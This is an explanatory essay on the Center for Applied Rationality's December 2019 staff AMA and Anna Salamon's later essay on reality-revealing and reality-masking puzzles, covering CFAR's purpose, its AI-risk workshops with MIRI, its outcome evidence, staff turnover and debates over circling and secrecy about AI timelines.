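# The Center for Applied Rationality's 2019 staff AMA and Anna Salamon's later reflections

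## What CFAR did in 2019 and what its staff said it was for

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) is a Californian non-profit that teaches techniques for reasoning and decision-making, mostly in residential workshops of about four days. It grew out of LessWrong, a web forum about clear thinking and the risks of advanced AI. The forum's founding texts are the Sequences, essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky on how a mind can form beliefs that match the world. Yudkowsky also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a computer science and mathematics group. MIRI (2019) said it wanted to understand how to "aim" future general-purpose AI systems at known goals, a problem usually called AI alignment. Anna Salamon is one of CFAR's four founding members and sat on MIRI's board in 2019.

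According to the *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, CFAR gained non-profit status in July 2011 as the Feynman Foundation and was using its present name by May 2012. Salamon counts January 2012 as its real beginning. It first ran short "minicamps", then paid workshops from 2013. At the end of 2013, CFAR told donors that its first workshops had worked only for people who already knew the Sequences, but that newcomers, including a police officer and a Spanish teacher, were now largely happy with them. In late 2016, CFAR publicly shifted its focus toward AI safety in a post titled *CFAR’s new focus, and AI Safety*. A follow-up that December discussed what people had wanted from its earlier neutrality between causes. In 2018 it opened a permanent venue in Bodega Bay, on the coast north of San Francisco. Telleen-Lawton (2019), a staff member, put revenue for that year at about $2.2 million,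 half of it general support from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity concerned with threats to humanity's survival. By 2019, Salamon's three fellow founding members, Julia Galef, Val Smith and Andrew Critch, had left the staff.

### The question thread of December 2019

During its fundraiser that winter, CFAR invited LessWrong readers to ask its staff questions. Salamon opened the thread, *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA* ("Ask Me Anything") (2019). The main session ran for 24 hours from 10 a.m. Pacific time on December 20, a month after protesters had barricaded CFAR's alumni reunion. Staff kept adding answers until about January 2, and the thread reached about 320 comments.

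Salamon told readers that she, Tim Telleen-Lawton, Adam Scholl and others would speak for themselves, not for CFAR, and might answer the same question differently. She said individual speech is often more interesting and easier to produce quickly. This makes it harder to tell what CFAR believed as an organization. The account of its purpose below is mostly the view of Salamon, who had a large say in strategy but did not claim to have polled her colleagues.

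One person asked what CFAR was for, remarking that Scholl had more or less admitted in a recent post that CFAR was bad at explaining this.

### Common sense and singularity scenarios

Salamon's best attempt at an answer was that CFAR was the "Center for Bridging between Common Sense and Singularity Scenarios". She used "singularity scenarios" to mean futures in which advanced AI radically changes or ends human civilization. Staff had been joking about the name for months, but CFAR's goals for 2020 included making what it did and what people thought it did match, with a new name if necessary.

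Salamon argued that people who come to take such scenarios seriously find it deeply disorienting, typically more so than losing a cherished childhood religion, and that they keep running into the same few confusions. An institution can therefore collect the ideas that helped earlier people and pass them on to later ones. She added that everyday judgment relies on received wisdom and feedback from experience. These give little guidance about a future unlike anything in the past, so the further ahead people try to see, the more they depend on the kind of careful reasoning the Sequences teach. She also wanted to learn how teams, as well as individuals, could keep a workable culture while thinking about such scenarios.

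In January 2020 Salamon published an essay, *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles*, that developed the comparison with religion using two common-sense beliefs, that it is worth getting out of bed in the morning and that it is okay to care about one's friends. Most religious people and most atheists hold both. But it is fairly common for people who lose their faith to doubt both for a while, because the reasons they had learned for these beliefs depended on God. In the AMA's version, someone notices that God is a poor explanation of the fossil record and immediately concludes that friends' lives no longer count as real and meaningful.

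CFAR calls this a bucket error. The person has put two separate questions into one mental bucket, so a new answer to the first changes the answer to the second. The person should fix this by separating the questions and looking for other reasons behind the second answer, not by taking back the first. This takes effort because losing belief in God really does change some things, and the new atheist has to work out which.

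One post Salamon wished she had time to write was about a rule of thumb for catching such errors. It reverses the motto that the truth should destroy whatever it can. If a new belief seems to destroy something worth keeping, such as the capacity for compassionate friendship, the person has probably picked up a false assumption along with it. Salamon called the rule only sometimes useful, and she directed suspicion at the added assumption rather than the unwelcome fact. A careless person could still use the rule to dismiss any fact they disliked.

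Her examples of how singularity scenarios affect people come from conversations with what she called "small hundreds" of people over twelve years. Some concern rest and small pleasures. A person used to buy a hot cocoa now and then because there was nothing important to do with the money. Now there is, and the person wonders with each cup whether buying it means not caring. Friendship can suffer too. Someone new to these scenarios is at the beach with friends, beer and a guitar because the beach was on a to-do list as a guard against burnout, and the friends seem to be making meaningless noises unconnected with what will eventually happen to everyone.

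Other people wonder whether they still have to be honest when the whole future is at stake and a lie would be expedient. Salamon answers that the justification for honesty many people grew up with no longer holds in that situation, but that honesty has other justifications, many of which apply more strongly when the stakes are high. In the AMA, she described ethics as a practical art of coordinating large groups over long periods. She thought people should return their shopping carts, or at least not invent excuses about being too important to the future.

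Newcomers also defer, reasoning that AI risk matters enormously, so they should pick someone at MIRI and assume that person knows more than they do about their own careers.

Salamon regarded all of these as fixable mistakes. She wrote that no single one affected most people, and that those who had them often got over them. Her larger claim, that the scenarios unsettle people more than losing a religion does, is harder to assess because it rests on her impressions of people she talked to, many of whom she met through the community whose effects are in question. She gave no count or comparison group. One reader of the AMA had noticed that the confusions seemed rarer among people who worked full-time on such risks, and rarer in effective altruism, a neighboring movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, than among LessWrong's rationalists. The reader suggested that staff at these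 organizations might already have recovered, or that troubled people might not end up in such jobs. Colleagues who share the belief might also be a support, and much of the damage might come from living at odds with everyone else, in which case newcomers would need like-minded company more than a curriculum.

Another reader proposed a name built on "effective epistemics", roughly good methods for reaching true beliefs. The respondent answered that common sense also has the robustness of habits tested by experience, which good methods alone lack. But the respondent conceded that it might be impossible to keep this robustness in situations far from those the experience came from. That is a large concession, since it leaves open whether the bridge can be completed.

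Salamon thought the simpler remedy of reasoning about AI abstractly, keeping feelings out of it, helped some researchers, but she doubted that it was enough. She wrote in the January essay that the subject affects people more than they realize, and that some who call it merely abstract burst into tears when asked certain questions. She also believed that the best research needs a vivid, felt grasp of the problem, and cited the physicist Richard Feynman, who took pains to picture the physics he was working on. Many people had told her that they avoided the topic for fear of breaking down, and that things they found at CFAR gave them the confidence to approach it, though she knew of at least one who later judged that confidence mistaken.

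A reader of the AMA who still shared several of the confusions asked how CFAR actually helps with them, which was the weakest part of the account. Salamon gave a fuller but modest answer in the January essay. She wrote that CFAR gave people a chance to talk to others who had been through the same thing, showed them what bucket errors about AI tend to look like, and explained why hobbies and honesty still matter when the stakes are high. It also discussed the unilateralist's curse, the danger that when any member of a group can act alone, the most overconfident member will. Salamon called the help partial and cited participants who said they had found it useful.

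### The workshops

CFAR did most of its work on AI through two programs run jointly with MIRI: AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS), a series of workshops that began in 2018, and the MIRI Summer Fellows Program (MSFP), which lasted two to three weeks. In the AMA, Salamon said that educating possible alignment researchers had taken up about half of the staff's workshop-days over the previous year. General workshops, alumni reunions and alumni workshops unrelated to AI had taken about 30% over the previous two years. Because the two shares cover different periods, they cannot be added to work out how much time CFAR spent on other things.

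In its year-end progress report, CFAR (2019) used a different measure, staff time, and reported that AIRCS alone had taken up roughly a third of it since 2018. CFAR had kept its total number of workshop-days about constant for three years, so the new program must have grown at the expense of older ones.

An AIRCS workshop mixed technical material on AI with practice in thinking through whether there is a risk at all and how one might align a superintelligence. Much of the discussion was about how to keep the size of the stakes from overwhelming a person's basic sanity. Many participants came more than once, returning to work or university for some months between visits while they absorbed the ideas. Salamon also treated the workshops as "sandboxes", small temporary cultures where she could try out conditions for research, because she wanted MIRI and other long-lived teams to develop sound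 cultures of their own. MSFP had produced research staff but also, by her account, most of CFAR's least stable alumni. She expected to replace it in the coming year with repeated shorter workshops.

Accounts of what these programs were for differed. In its progress report, CFAR described AIRCS as designed to recruit and train programmers. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that recommended a grant of $1,000,000 to CFAR over two years, wrote that its main interest in the workshops was that they drew people into effective altruism and, it hoped, into more impactful work. Salamon accepted that AIRCS would do well on measures of outreach and changed careers, but she did not think they captured its main purpose, which was to help people become more oriented and capable around these topics alongside others trying to do the same. It is much harder for a funder to establish whether people are better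 oriented than to count career changes, and a workshop could produce many career changes while doing badly at helping people become better oriented.

CFAR's general workshop, which it called its mainline workshop, was not specific to AI. It taught methods such as the "inner simulator", in which people consult what they actually expect to happen instead of what they would say they believe, and "double crux", in which two people who disagree look for the underlying points that would change their minds. Participants got four follow-up calls. CFAR was also training new instructors in 2019 and had 20 candidates in the program by the end of August. A central skill in that training was noticing what is really going on in a student's head while teaching them a technique.

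Effective altruists often asked Salamon why CFAR ran mainline workshops at all, when the AI programs had a better chance of helping many people. She answered that without them CFAR would feel "like a table without enough legs", liable to stand for a while and then fall over. She called spreading nonstandard mental tools a "tricky and scary thing to do", and wanted to try the tools on many kinds of thoughtful people who would report when an idea seemed terrible or disrupted their lives. Methods developed only on would-be alignment researchers might not fit anyone else.

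This is a sensible reason for a varied clientele, but it does not make the mainline workshops independent of AI. In *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles* Salamon wrote that CFAR had built several of their classes as practice for moves that thinking about alignment requires, above all the move of having one's own thoughts where most people would copy the neighbors. She traced CFAR's growth to three linked questions. Will AI radically transform the future, and how? How can a mind get a grip on that question without settling into accidental nonsense? And how can people stay humane and sensible while they do so? The second had dominated most of CFAR's history, she wrote, and the third had come to the fore in the past year. (She also suspected that some of the teaching had weakened people's ordinary defenses against bad ideas.)

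The curriculum had moved in the same direction. One reader of the AMA had the impression that CFAR now cared more about personal growth and intuition than about forecasting with explicit probabilities, where success is easy to score. A CFAR staff member agreed that the emphasis had moved away from forecasting, but described the new skills as forming hypotheses, noticing confusion, communicating subtle intuitions and, for lack of a better phrase, "not going insane when thinking about x-risk" (risks to humanity's survival). The staff member thought alignment researchers needed these skills more than they needed well-calibrated probabilities, but saw an argument for moving back a little toward forecasting in case CFAR's core assumptions were wrong.

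### Why not merge with MIRI?

Salamon said that over the previous two years the joint programs had helped educate "a sizable number of MIRI hires" and a smaller but still important number of people who went elsewhere. She referred readers to the progress report for brief details. Her answer in the AMA contains no figure. A reader who pointed out a typo quoted an earlier draft, in which she had written "N" in place of the number of hires and granted that some of them would have joined MIRI anyway. At the end of 2017 MIRI had set a goal of hiring around ten researchers in two years, so even a handful of people would be a sizable number. It is difficult to isolate a workshop's effect on any one hire, especially because Salamon both ran AIRCS workshops and helped with MIRI's hiring.

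Her own work shows how closely the two organizations were connected. She had worked about 25 to 60 hours a week for CFAR since its founding, and she gave most of her remaining working attention to MIRI, which did not employ her. For instance, she would sit down with a MIRI researcher who felt stuck and try to help them make progress again.

One commenter asked why CFAR shouldn't be dissolved into MIRI and its material used to train MIRI's new staff. The commenter argued that rationality training was not obviously useful enough to need its own organization, especially now that CFAR had a well-tested curriculum, and that the case for merging was even stronger if CFAR was an effective recruiter for MIRI.

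One brief reply was that it mattered at least as much for CFAR to train people who ended up at OpenAI, DeepMind or the Future of Humanity Institute, a research center at Oxford. Another was that CFAR's methods surely had uses beyond machine learning. The first is the better argument, because a training program inside MIRI would have an incentive to keep its best students, and researchers at other laboratories would have less reason to attend. Salamon's image of the table does not settle the matter, since MIRI could in principle have run general workshops too. Formal independence also does not resolve the concern raised by her example of the newcomer who hands over career decisions to someone at MIRI, because people in that state of mind were arriving at workshops that MIRI co-ran and hired from.

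### Questions about mistakes and cults

Some readers used the AMA to ask about CFAR's failings. One asked what staff considered its biggest mistake, and another asked which mistakes had taught them most. A third quoted Yudkowsky's line "Every Cause Wants to be a Cult", said that an organization selling life-changing retreats looks like a high-risk case, and asked what specific steps CFAR was taking to avoid becoming one. GreaterWrong, which mirrors LessWrong's threads, shows no reply to any of the three, though a mirror can miss comments.

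Staff did admit to faults on other topics. Salamon, asked why so many early employees had left, wrote that she had not been easy to work with and had not known how to make CFAR an easy place to work. In January 2019, Telleen-Lawton told newsletter readers that CFAR was examining its own mistakes after an alumnus was accused of causing serious harm. On December 29, eight days after the AMA's main session closed, CFAR edited its progress report to mention mistakes in its dealings with one community member.

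Asked which outside organization would be most useful to CFAR, Salamon imagined a "Society for Maintaining a Very Basic Standard of Behavior", the nearest thing to a safeguard that she discussed. Members would accept a few minimal rules, such as no physical violence, and agree to keep anyone in bad standing away from community events. All members, or a randomly chosen jury, would vote anonymously on who was in bad standing. Members could honor a verdict while openly disagreeing with it, which she thought would make exclusion less creepy. She doubted that any individual or small committee could do the job, because the Bay Area community had split into factions that did not trust one another's judgment even about basic norms. Her proposal dealt with misconduct among members of that community, although the reader had asked about CFAR itself and what a retreat organization does to the people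 who attend.

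## What evidence staff gave that the training helped or harmed

Salamon's favorite question in *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA* came from Ben Pace, who went to CFAR events and valued much about them. He thought that at least a quarter of the people he met there had probably not read the Sequences, and he was not sure that all of CFAR's staff had. Pace saw the Sequences as a shared standard of argument. He thought their readers expect one another to say where the evidence for a belief came from, and hold that evidence of a given strength justifies a definite change of mind. He doubted that, without such a standard, groups larger than ten or twenty could talk productively about questions that experiments do not settle.

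He also complained that CFAR did not write down its insights where others could check and build on them. He compared CFAR to a private company that does valuable work and keeps what it learns to itself. He predicted that many attendees would keep discovering useful things about themselves but in five years would still have nothing to add to shared knowledge.

Pace's example was Val Smith, who had written publicly of experiencing enlightenment. Oliver Habryka, another LessWrong user, had asked for evidence that a third party could verify, because someone whose life has improved and someone who only feels that it has will give the same glowing testimony. Smith seemed not to see why anyone would ask, and Pace was worried that such a person had fitted naturally into CFAR. One commenter replied that Smith had misunderstood Habryka's point. A former staff member added that some colleagues had resisted,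 and that the matter had been contentious inside CFAR for quite a while.

Pace's suspicion about the Sequences was correct. CFAR answered that five of its staff had read them and been deeply shaped by them, two had read about a third, and two had read little. It planned sabbatical months for 2020 partly to give staff time to read them. Salamon said that workshops gave participants a printed portion of the Sequences, and that at least 95% of the people at alumni reunions seemed to her pretty good at remembering that beliefs are for true things. She agreed that CFAR should do more to encourage reasoning that others can check piece by piece. She wrote that this is hard to teach to people who come for their own benefit, because it mostly helps the group, and only over a long time.

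Adam Scholl replied that CFAR was more in the business of helping to create scientists than of doing science. At AIRCS workshops he often met engineers who had become confused about whether any goal could be "good". To clear up this confusion, he would point at a tree and describe it as a member of a species, as an object in front of them and as an arrangement of particles. He would then show that "good" likewise needs a stated sense, such as good by one's present preferences or by society's.

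If CFAR's product is scientists, the evidence should lie in what those people later do, and Salamon said that a good number of AI safety researchers gave CFAR some of the credit for how they work. Pace was grateful for the answer and still not satisfied. He thought researchers could reasonably spend about five years on paths they cannot justify to others, but then had to come back with something others could use. CFAR was nearly eight years old. Making work checkable, he added, is often how people find out for themselves whether it is true. (He still thought donors should fund everything CFAR did.)

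### Explicit and tacit knowledge

Salamon proposed reconciling the Sequences with CFAR's more intuitive material through a distinction that AIRCS instructors had been teaching for about a year. Explicit knowledge is made up of claims that people can state, check piece by piece and share. Tacit knowledge is skill that nobody can fully put into words. The claim "Amy knows how to ride a bicycle" is explicit, but Amy's ability to balance is tacit, since it relies on signals to her muscles that she cannot observe. She cannot teach Bob to balance just by talking to him, and she cannot inspect her own movements to see which keep her upright and which are superstition. Scientific findings are explicit, while the sense of which hypotheses are worth testing is tacit.

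Salamon wanted the distinction to prevent two errors. People who give no weight to what they know "in their gut" will struggle with early research, which often means following a hunch they can't yet defend. Others treat the gut feeling as settled knowledge and build on it, for instance by concluding that the future just can't be that weird. A newcomer to AI safety has to take a hunch seriously enough to develop it without mistaking it for a result.

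She named Said Achmiz, a frequent LessWrong commenter, as someone who tended toward the first error. Achmiz answered that this was plainly untrue, because as a designer he relied on taste all the time and could not possibly explain every detail of every design decision.

Tacit knowledge should still be tested. By Salamon's definition, observers can judge it by how well the person who has it gets around in the relevant part of the world. For example, they can see whether Amy falls off without knowing how she balances. Achmiz was asking for this kind of evidence about circling.

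### The dispute over circling

Circling is a group conversation practice in which people describe what they feel and notice about one another in the moment. Scholl explained that many promising people around CFAR seemed bad at sensing other people's feelings. This mattered for research because an early sense of which question is exciting often exists only as a feeling, and a colleague who can sense that feeling can learn from it. CFAR therefore went to people who practice this skill. Scholl admitted that CFAR had also employed a few people who seemed to like circling for its own sake and sometimes talked about it in ways he found "epistemically unhealthy".

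Achmiz asked what showed that circlers had the skill. A CFAR respondent, speaking personally, pointed to the feedback circlers get. One person in a circle might guess that another feels defensive, and the other might reply that the feeling is more like righteousness. Someone who makes thousands of such guesses and hears the answers could plausibly improve, whereas most energy healers get no comparable correction. Achmiz doubted that the answers were reliable or that the skill would carry over to other settings. His main objection was that the argument went from "this should work" to "this works" without the step of checking.

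The respondent largely conceded the point. The reasons they gave for interest in circling were that Salamon and others thought highly of it, one practitioner was "supposedly" good at detecting lies, two strangers who had seemed unusually attentive turned out to be circlers, and it had brought the respondent a few personal realizations. They called this evidence much weaker than a large result that outsiders could verify, and said circling did not meet their own standard for what to spend time on. They had done about a thousand hours of it, which had improved their ability to connect with some people but, they thought, had also caused psychological damage that took six months to repair.

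Another commenter suggested a test. Two people who disagree about politics, or about MIRI's approach to AI, would circle together, and each would then try to state the other's position well enough to pass for someone who holds it. They would be compared with pairs who had spent the time on ordinary discussion. The test would have been easy to run, and the skill it measures is close to what Scholl wanted circling for. By 2019 CFAR was doing much less circling, partly because its main advocate on the staff had left and partly because many staff felt they were gaining less from further practice.

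### Trade knowledge and the handbook

A CFAR instructor gave the broadest defense of the organization's methods in an exchange about workshop lighting. Scholl had recommended very specific lighting, including yellowish shades and bulbs that render colors accurately, and Achmiz asked what tests the recommendation was based on. The instructor replied that most of what CFAR knew was "trade knowledge". Staff had spent a lot of time with people whose beliefs and urges conflicted, had tried things, and had kept what seemed to work. The instructor compared this to a carpenter sorting knots in wood into three kinds that make no sense to a botanist, which doesn't matter to the carpenter because the aim is to work the wood. The instructor admitted that a trade can settle on decent methods and never find better ones.

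Achmiz replied that a carpenter can show a cabinet to people who know nothing about carpentry and they can see that it is well made, but that CFAR had "considerable difficulty" producing anything equivalent.

His objection is strong because the analogy depends on the feature that CFAR lacked. Staff did offer some examples from their own lives. One logged every visit to a swimming pool without trying to change anything, and over two months the average visit became about 15 minutes shorter. Scholl strongly suspected that the techniques made CFAR work better, and he thought the organization had had a surprisingly large effect on AI safety for its size. He was not sure what evidence he could give that others could assess. Another contributor guessed that CFAR was succeeding "not much, not yet".

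The same view of knowledge helped keep CFAR's handbook private. The instructor thought the handbook was a good reminder of the techniques but did not convey them well to someone who had never practiced them in person. A staff member who had left in October 2018 listed older worries: that the text would offer false hope without the workshop, that people would quote misleading fragments of it, and that readers who met a weak version of a technique would be harder to teach the real one. The last worry may be justified, but it also makes it easy to explain away cases where a reader tries a technique and gets nothing from it. CFAR eventually put the handbook online, according to a later comment in the thread. Outsiders could then examine the techniques, but they still needed separate evidence that the techniques worked.

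### What CFAR measured

Staff gathered most of their feedback by watching people. Instructors tried to notice whether a skill suited a particular student or was making the student worse at something. Afterwards, CFAR paired participants with mentors, talked to them in follow-up calls and met them at reunions. Staff compared impressions at a weekly colloquium. Salamon saw merit in randomized trials, which randomly assign people to get the training or not, but thought them far too slow for designing the details of a class. She could imagine using them to test whether a whole curriculum had some broad effect.

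Dan Keys, who handled CFAR's data, gave similar reasons in a LessWrong thread, *No standard metric for CFAR workshops?*. Scores on standard psychological scales arrived months after a workshop, required data from several workshops to distinguish an effect from noise, and could not isolate the effect of one class. He used them to check that the workshop was having some effect. These limits explain why CFAR did not run trials on individual classes, but they are not a reason to avoid an occasional trial of the whole workshop, like the small one CFAR ran in 2012.

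CFAR's main outcome study, *2015 Longitudinal Study* (Keys, 2015), was larger. It compared people's survey answers from about a week before a four-day workshop with their answers roughly a year later. Of the 196 people who completed the first survey, 135 completed the second. Keys didn't include a control group because he would have had to find people who wanted to come and then keep them away for a year. He reported each change as an effect size, *d*, which is the average score afterwards minus the average before, divided by the standard deviation of the scores before. A *d* of 0.3 would move someone from the middle of the original group to about its 62nd percentile.

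| Outcome | Change (*d*) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Effective approaches to projects | 0.45 | Yes |
| Emotions help more than they hinder | 0.41 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with work or study | 0.36 | Yes |
| Rate of picking up useful techniques | 0.34 | Yes |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | Yes |
| Happiness | 0.19 | Yes |
| Emotional stability | 0.13 | Yes |
| One logic puzzle | 0.19 | No |
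| Income | 0.05 | No |
| Useful conversations | 0.02 | No |
| Hours worked | −0.10 | No |

The two largest changes are the least trustworthy because both come from scales that CFAR wrote. Keys warned that the workshop may have changed which answer people thought was the good one. For example, someone who has just learned that planning for obstacles is wise has a new reason to report doing it. The gains in happiness and conscientiousness are smaller but come from established scales.

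The study provided almost no evidence about whether the workshop improved reasoning. Keys included tests of four biases and errors, but to avoid practice effects he gave each question to half the people before the workshop and the other half after it. This made the groups so small that three of the biases did not show up reliably even among people who had not yet attended. On the fourth test, the logic puzzle, 34% of those tested before the workshop and 43% of those tested after it answered correctly, a difference that chance could easily produce. Keys said the study did not focus on the accuracy of people's beliefs or their effect on the world, but these are the outcomes that matter most for CFAR's stated purpose.

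He checked for other explanations. People who disliked the workshop might have skipped the second survey, so he followed up with non-respondents from two workshops until 88% had answered, and the average effect there was the same as in the full sample. Conscientiousness rises with age by only about 0.03 a year at the participants' stage of life. People who waited longer before the second survey had not improved more, which counts against gradual improvement unrelated to CFAR.

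That last check does not rule out a quick rebound. If people sign up for a workshop when their lives feel stuck, many will feel better within months whatever they do. Keys asked five colleagues whether participants tended to arrive at a high or a low point. On average they leaned very slightly toward a high point, but they stressed that they were guessing. A control group would have tested directly for such a rebound.

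*My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop*, written by a participant a decade later, still relied on this survey and compared the gain in work satisfaction with the effect of antidepressants, about 0.3 over placebo. The comparison unfairly favors CFAR because researchers had already subtracted the improvement of patients on placebo from the antidepressant figure, while nobody had made a similar adjustment to CFAR's.

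CFAR (2017) then tried to measure what alumni did for the world. Staff read survey answers and counted a person if their path now looked high-impact, was substantially better than their old one, and had changed in significant part because of CFAR. They counted 159 of 894 alumni, although only about half had answered. The 159 included 15 people who had worked at or with MIRI and 28 who were heading for technical AI safety but had no job or record in it yet. Another 32 qualified mainly through donations, where the threshold was $5,000 or a plan to give 5% of income.

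CFAR also profiled 22 of its most promising alumni and asked each what they would be doing if they had never met CFAR. An earlier case study of this kind described Benya Fallenstein, who had been reluctant to leave a PhD for MIRI. Talking with a CFAR staff member after a 2013 workshop, she worked out what made leaving feel so bad and saw that it was fixable. She went on to become a leading researcher at MIRI. Her story is good evidence that the conversation mattered to her. But all 12 of the profiled alumni who worked directly on AI safety had known about the subject before they came to CFAR, and it was already a major focus for eight of them. CFAR acknowledged that this method would tend to miss anyone it had steered away from better work, so the profiles could not show whether the training also did harm.

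### Costs to staff and participants

Staff volunteered most of the evidence of harm in the AMA. In 2013, Salamon had expected people to work at CFAR for a year or two, grow more capable and leave. She had not expected that spending too much of the year at workshops would be hard on them. A workshop encourages people to change how they think, and they then need ordinary days to find out which changes hold up and to settle back into their longer-term selves. Instructors who went from one workshop to the next did not get enough of those days.

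She suspected that the same problem had made some MSFP alumni unstable. Besides replacing that program with shorter workshops, CFAR planned a new pattern of rest days for staff. It later announced new workshops that would spend their second half on fitting the skills into everyday life, with nature walks and unhurried time. These changes fit her explanation, but she gave no figures on how many people had become unstable or how stable they had been before they arrived.

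One respondent reported that the median employee had stayed 2.2 years, compared with 4.2 years for Americans in general. Seven people had left within their first year, which the respondent gave as 32%, implying only about 22 employees in all.

A reader pointed out that the American figure measures how long people have been in their current job so far. If everybody stayed in every job for exactly 40 years, a survey would catch workers at all stages, and the median answer would be about 20. The reader estimated that the median total time Americans stay in a job is about eight years, somewhat less for younger people, which makes CFAR look worse.

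But a survey of current jobs also has a bias in the other direction, because it includes long jobs more often than short ones. Suppose an office has two desks, and one person sits at the first for 40 years while the second gets a new occupant every year. On any given day half the staff are in a 40-year job, although 40 of the 41 jobs lasted a single year. CFAR's median seems to count each employee once, including those who left quickly, so it should be compared with the median for all the jobs Americans start, which is lower than the median for the jobs they hold on a given day. CFAR was also too young for anyone to have stayed longer than eight years. The figures therefore don't show that its turnover was unusual.

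The effect of turnover on CFAR's knowledge may matter more than the turnover rate. One reader argued that with a median stay of two years, nobody would get deep enough into the work and most of the research would be lost. A respondent agreed that some had been lost but was not very worried, since a teaching organization is relatively good at passing on what it knows. This is hard to reconcile with the trade-knowledge defense, which holds that the important skills pass slowly from person to person. Duncan Sabien, who had done much to make the classes clear and the organization predictable, left in 2018. Salamon thought the workshops had survived his departure well, but said there might be gaps he would see that the remaining staff could not.

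### Secrecy about AI timelines

In the AMA, a reader asked about a belief that many people around CFAR were acting on. The reader had heard from at least two sources that the leaders of MIRI and CFAR, Salamon in particular, expected very powerful AI soon and thought disaster was likely, and asked whether this was true.

Pace responded that he thought many people worried about AI had come to expect it soon because they noticed that respected figures were frightened. He compared them to a herd running from a jaguar, where most animals have not seen the jaguar and run because the others are running, which is usually sensible. Economists call this an information cascade. Each person treats the others' behavior as evidence, so a crowd can become sure of something that very few of its members have examined.

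The secrecy on top of this troubled him. In his experience, well-informed people at MIRI, OpenAI and elsewhere often advised against sharing their reasons, though he did not recall ever discussing the subject with anyone at CFAR. He accepted that some information is dangerous to publish. But people were changing their careers because of these estimates, and without the reasons they could not tell whether the alarm was justified. He doubted that those keeping the reasons secret had thought nearly as much about this problem as about the danger of publishing.

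One commenter in the thread had half believed for about two years that MIRI's staff got scared after the AI researcher Dario Amodei spoke about short timelines at a conference, although nobody at MIRI had ever told the commenter so. Another commenter called the idea that MIRI deferred to Amodei "not even remotely reasonable".

Others objected that MIRI had not been silent, and collected public statements in which Yudkowsky and his colleagues discussed how soon such AI might arrive. Pace himself praised Yudkowsky's essays on the subject as the best attempt anyone had made to explain their reasoning. The reader who had asked the question already knew these statements, and had asked because they did not sound like what the reader had heard in private.

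## How training in reasoning can hide parts of reality

Two weeks after CFAR's staff finished answering questions, Salamon published *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles*, the essay in which she compared taking AI seriously to losing a religion. It also describes a second worry, that people who teach reasoning can unintentionally learn how to stop themselves and their students from noticing things. She wished she had been able to put this into words when CFAR began.

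Salamon compared skills to coral reefs, which polyps build bit by bit for their own reasons and which other creatures can later use. She thought that mathematics, music and marketing had grown in the same way, as people tinkered with whatever problems they had. If so, someone who learns one of these skills also picks up the habits that the tinkering rewarded, which may not have included seeing clearly.

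### Two kinds of puzzle

A reality-revealing puzzle is a problem that teaches people more about the world as they solve it. Salamon's example is a child whittling a stick with a pocket knife. The wood gives way or splits depending on what the child does, which teaches them about bark, woodchips and the movements of their own hands.

A reality-masking puzzle is a problem that, when a person solves it, trains some process to hide part of the world from them. The same child may be working on one as she carves the same stick. If she wants to believe that she carves well, she may gradually get better at not noticing when a carving falls short of her hopes.

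Salamon had done this herself as a math tutor. She would explain something and, without realizing it, cue the student to act as though the explanation made sense. When the student did, she felt that she had explained it well, and this small reward made her more likely to give the cue again. After some months, she rarely saw signs of confusion, though the students could be as confused as ever. This could happen without anyone lying, and a commenter called kerspoon listed other ways a tutor could cause it by accident, such as answering her own questions before the student has had time to think.

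Ordinary skill loss doesn't count as masking, because it is a side effect of learning something else. Someone who learns the Dvorak keyboard layout may get slower on QWERTY, and someone used to the blunt arguments of a math department may be less tactful elsewhere for a while. But typing practice doesn't reward the typist for failing to see her mistakes, whereas the tutor got her reward exactly when the sign of confusion disappeared.

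### The puzzles behind CFAR

Salamon believed that three linked reality-revealing puzzles had shaped CFAR: what AI will do to the future, how to think clearly about that, and how to stay humane meanwhile. She presented CFAR's best-known techniques as practice for the second. When she raised AI and the long-term future with people, even rather good scientists, they often had only a stray intuition, such as that AIs would never harm us because they are our offspring. CFAR wanted people to practice forming their own thoughts about everyday problems before trying it on AI.

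*Murphyjitsu*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook, explains how to check a plan with the inner simulator, the technique of consulting one's real expectations. Planners imagine hearing, months from now, that the plan has failed. If the news doesn't surprise them, they never really expected the plan to work, and should fix whatever seems most likely to have gone wrong. Salamon hoped that people who had found their expectations useful this way would also consult them about AI, without waiting for a credential that entitled them to an opinion.

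Double crux was meant to help people discuss such expectations. Someone with a vague feeling that AI will be safe uses thought experiments until they can state some of the reasons behind the feeling. They can then compare those reasons with the reasons of someone who feels the opposite. In goal factoring, people list what is good and bad about something they do and look for an alternative with more of the good. Salamon gave the example of a PhD student who could save four months by finishing early, and so should be willing to spend several hours working out how to get their advisor's permission.

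*Murphyjitsu* warns that the inner simulator gives people confident predictions even about things they have never experienced. For example, many drivers slam on the brakes the first time they skid on ice, because braking has always stopped the car before. Advanced AI is much further from anyone's experience than an icy road, so a person can use the technique correctly and still form a firm but very unreliable belief about AI.

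### The epistemic immune system

People arrive at a workshop with many habits that protect them from nonsense beliefs and rash actions. Salamon called these habits the epistemic immune system. They also make it harder to think about AI risk, or about leaving a job or a relationship, so an instructor who sincerely wants to help has a reason to weaken them. The instructor is then in much the same position as the math tutor. When a participant stops objecting, the class seems to have gone well, but the instructor cannot easily tell whether the participant has understood the argument or has only lost the habit that produced the objection.

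Salamon thought the Sequences made some effort to weaken three of these habits: dismissing a claim because it sounds absurd, keeping beliefs about one subject from affecting beliefs about others, and saying "I don't know" without evidence that others would accept as legitimate. The last habit protects people from making up an answer and acting on it. Someone who gives it up can use hunches and indirect evidence, which are most of what anyone has to go on about advanced AI.

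Eli Tyre, a LessWrong user, considered saying "I don't know" a crucial skill. He would say it first and then offer his guesses, labeled as guesses, because people who believe the first thing that comes to mind are unlikely to check it. This method keeps the benefit of guessing and most of the protection against accepting guesses unchecked, so there seems to be little reason to weaken the habit of saying "I don't know."

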